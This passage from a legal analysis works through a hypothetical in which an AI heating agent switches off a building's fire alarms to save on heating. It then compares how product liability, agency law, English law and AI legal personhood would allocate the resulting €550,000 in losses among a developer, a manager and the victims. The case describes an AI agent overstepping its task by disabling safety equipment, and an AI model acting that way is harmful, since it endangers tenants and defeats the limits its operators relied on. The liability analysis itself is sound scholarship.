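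The developer cannot reduce what it owes the tenants by arguing that the manager should never have given the agent access to the alarms. The rule matters because the manager could not pay its share. In some American states, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury there put 60% of the blame on the manager and 40% on the developer, the developer would pay €140,000 of the tenants' €350,000. The manager would owe the other €210,000 on top of the supplier's bill, but it has only €200,000, so €210,000 of the total losses would go unpaid.

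American juries may also blame the tenant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people to act as jurors in invented accidents involving generative AI, and 36% put some of the blame on the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the measure, they moved some of that blame to the victim or the user. If a jury put 10% of the blame on the injured tenant, she would lose €30,000 in most states, and everything in a state that bars claims by anyone partly at fault.

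Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI liable for the victim's full damages, whatever their share of the blame. That would help the tenant when blame moves to a manager who cannot pay, as long as the developer was careless too. She would still lose the part of her damages that corresponds to any blame moved to her.

If there was no defect and nobody was careless, the developer owes nothing and the manager owes only the supplier, so €430,000 goes unpaid. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended strict liability for operators of things like delivery robots, but this would probably not help here, because the group thought strict liability would typically not suit smart home appliances.

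The developer has the strongest reason to take care, since a proven defect costs it €350,000. A careful manager pays only the boiler bill. The developer also has to do most of the explaining, because the court can order it to disclose the agent's records. Those records would not show why the manager let a heating agent control fire alarms, and the manager has to explain that decision only if somebody accuses it of carelessness.

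### If the agent is an instrument

Suppose the victims can rely only on agency law, and the court treats the agent like an employee of the manager. Switching off the alarms was probably within the scope of its work, since it saved money on heating. The manager then owes all €550,000, pays €200,000, and leaves €350,000 unpaid. If the court finds that the agent was pursuing its own aim, the manager owes only the supplier, and €430,000 goes unpaid. The boiler order still binds the manager because the contract depends on what the supplier could reasonably believe.

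So vicarious liability adds only €80,000 to what the victims receive as a group, because that is all the manager has left after paying for the boilers. If the victims share the €200,000 in proportion to their claims, each gets about 36 cents per euro claimed. The injured tenant receives about €109,000, but the supplier's payment falls from €120,000 to about €44,000.

If vicarious liability did not cover the shop's lost profits, the shop would get nothing and the others would get a little more. The total unpaid would still be €350,000, because the manager would run out of money either way.

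The tenants have to prove that a careful human caretaker would not have silenced the alarms, and that the agent was doing its job when it silenced them. They do not have to show that the software was defective or that the manager was careless. The manager therefore has a good reason to keep the agent away from the alarms, though it cannot lose more than €200,000. Agency law alone gives the developer no such reason, but a contract that lets the manager recover the money from the developer would.

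The manager also has to explain what happened but may depend on the developer for the records. The Expert Group proposed that if records are missing, the court should presume the facts the victim needed the records to prove. An operator who had to pay because of this presumption could recover the money from a producer that had failed to build in logging.

A legal system can apply product liability and agency law together. If a defect is proven, the developer pays the tenants €350,000 and the manager pays the supplier and the shop €200,000, which covers all the losses.

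### The same accident in England

English law offers the victims less than either set of rules above. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on how existing English law applies to harm from AI. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because the system is not a legal person. It also concluded that strict product liability typically covers an AI system only when the system is part of a tangible product. If the heating agent is a cloud service, the tenants therefore have to prove negligence.

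They have a reasonable chance. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts "of the kind in question were unforeseeable". As with the frozen pipes, much depends on how broadly the court describes what the agent did. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports that the taskforce recognised this difficulty in its draft, since AI can reach a goal in ways that a reasonable programmer might struggle to predict.

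The shop has almost no chance of winning compensation. HSF Kramer explains that a claim for purely economic harm needs a special relationship, in which the defendant took on some responsibility to the claimant. Neither company had any dealings with the shop.

If only the developer was careless, it pays the tenants, and only the shop's €80,000 goes unpaid. If only the manager was careless, €350,000 goes unpaid. If neither was careless, €430,000 goes unpaid.

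A careful defendant can still be liable if it owes what English lawyers call a non-delegable duty. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the taskforce's example of a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. The trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. If a court recognised a similar duty to keep fire alarms working, a careful manager would owe the tenants compensation, but its €200,000 would leave €350,000 unpaid.

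### If the agent is a legal person

If the agent is the only defendant, it owes €550,000, pays €300,000 and leaves €250,000 unpaid. The victims recover more than under agency law alone because the agent has €300,000 and the manager only €200,000. An agent with no money would leave the whole €550,000 unpaid. Compulsory insurance could prevent that, but *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) notes that such safeguards would require substantial changes to existing law.

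If the victims can also sue the developer and prove a defect, the developer pays the tenants €350,000 and the agent pays the supplier and the shop €200,000. These payments cover all the losses, but the outcome could easily change.

Suppose all the victims claim from the agent at once and share its €300,000 in proportion to their claims. The tenants get about €191,000 from the agent and the remaining €159,000 from the developer. The supplier and the shop have nobody else to claim from, so together they lose about €91,000.

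What the insurance covers also matters. Suppose €100,000 of the agent's money is capital and the rest is a policy that covers only injuries and damaged property. The policy then pays nothing to the supplier or the shop, so they share the €100,000 in capital, and €100,000 goes unpaid. Even that policy may be hard to buy. The Expert Group warned that insurers may refuse to cover a new risk they cannot calculate, in which case compulsory insurance could keep the technology off the market.

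A court must also be able to attribute the act to the agent. If the agent ran an A-corp, the company that Arbel and colleagues propose, only what it did with the company's digital key would count as the company's act. The boiler supplier would presumably require the key, but the alarm system might accept commands without it. In that case the company would owe only the price of the boilers, and with no other defendant, €430,000 would go unpaid.

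The victims have less to prove than under the other categories, but only because of the assumption that the agent is liable without fault. A legislature could make the manager liable without fault too. The agent's funder and insurer have a reason to take care, but only for losses up to €300,000. If the developer is also liable, it has a reason to prevent the tenants' larger losses. The agent can hand over its records, but no human has to explain the decision to let it control the alarms unless the law requires a representative who can answer for it.

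### An insolvent developer or a missing manager

The table gives the results in thousands of euros. The last two columns each change one fact, so that the developer has no money in one and nobody can find the manager or its €200,000 in the other.

| Category and facts | Developer pays | Manager or agent pays | Unpaid | Unpaid if developer is insolvent | Unpaid if manager is untraceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
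| Property: defect, nobody careless | 350 | 120 | 80 | 430 | 200 |
| Property: defect, manager careless, shop's loss covered | 350 | 200 | 0 | 350 | 200 |
| Property: no defect, nobody careless | 0 | 120 | 430 | 430 | 550 |
| Instrument: within scope | 0 | 200 | 350 | 350 | 550 |
| Instrument: outside scope | 0 | 120 | 430 | 430 | 550 |
| Instrument: within scope, with a defect claim as well | 350 | 200 | 0 | 350 | 200 |
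| Legal person: agent is the only defendant | 0 | 300 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Legal person: with a defect claim as well | 350 | 200 | 0 | 250 | 0 |

The developer's insolvency changes only the four rows with a defect claim. The tenants might find another company to sue, such as a separate maker of the model. If nobody in the supply chain can pay, the directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money.

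If the manager can't be traced, every row changes except the last two. Suppose the management company was registered under false names and its owners have disappeared with the money. Agency law alone then gives the victims nothing, because the only person who owes them anything is gone. The supplier, whose claim was the easiest to prove, loses its €120,000 under both property and instrument rules. The developer's records may be the only way to find out what happened.

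The last two rows stay the same only if a court can still reach the agent's money, which is unlikely if the manager used false names.

Where insurance is compulsory, the Expert Group proposed a fund to compensate victims of unidentified or uninsured technology, modelled on the EU's rules for unidentified and uninsured drivers. This would not require the manager's cooperation. Under agency law, if the fund covered injuries and belongings, the loss left uncompensated by a missing manager would fall from €550,000 to €200,000. But the tenants would benefit only if the legislature had made insurance compulsory for heating agents before the fire.
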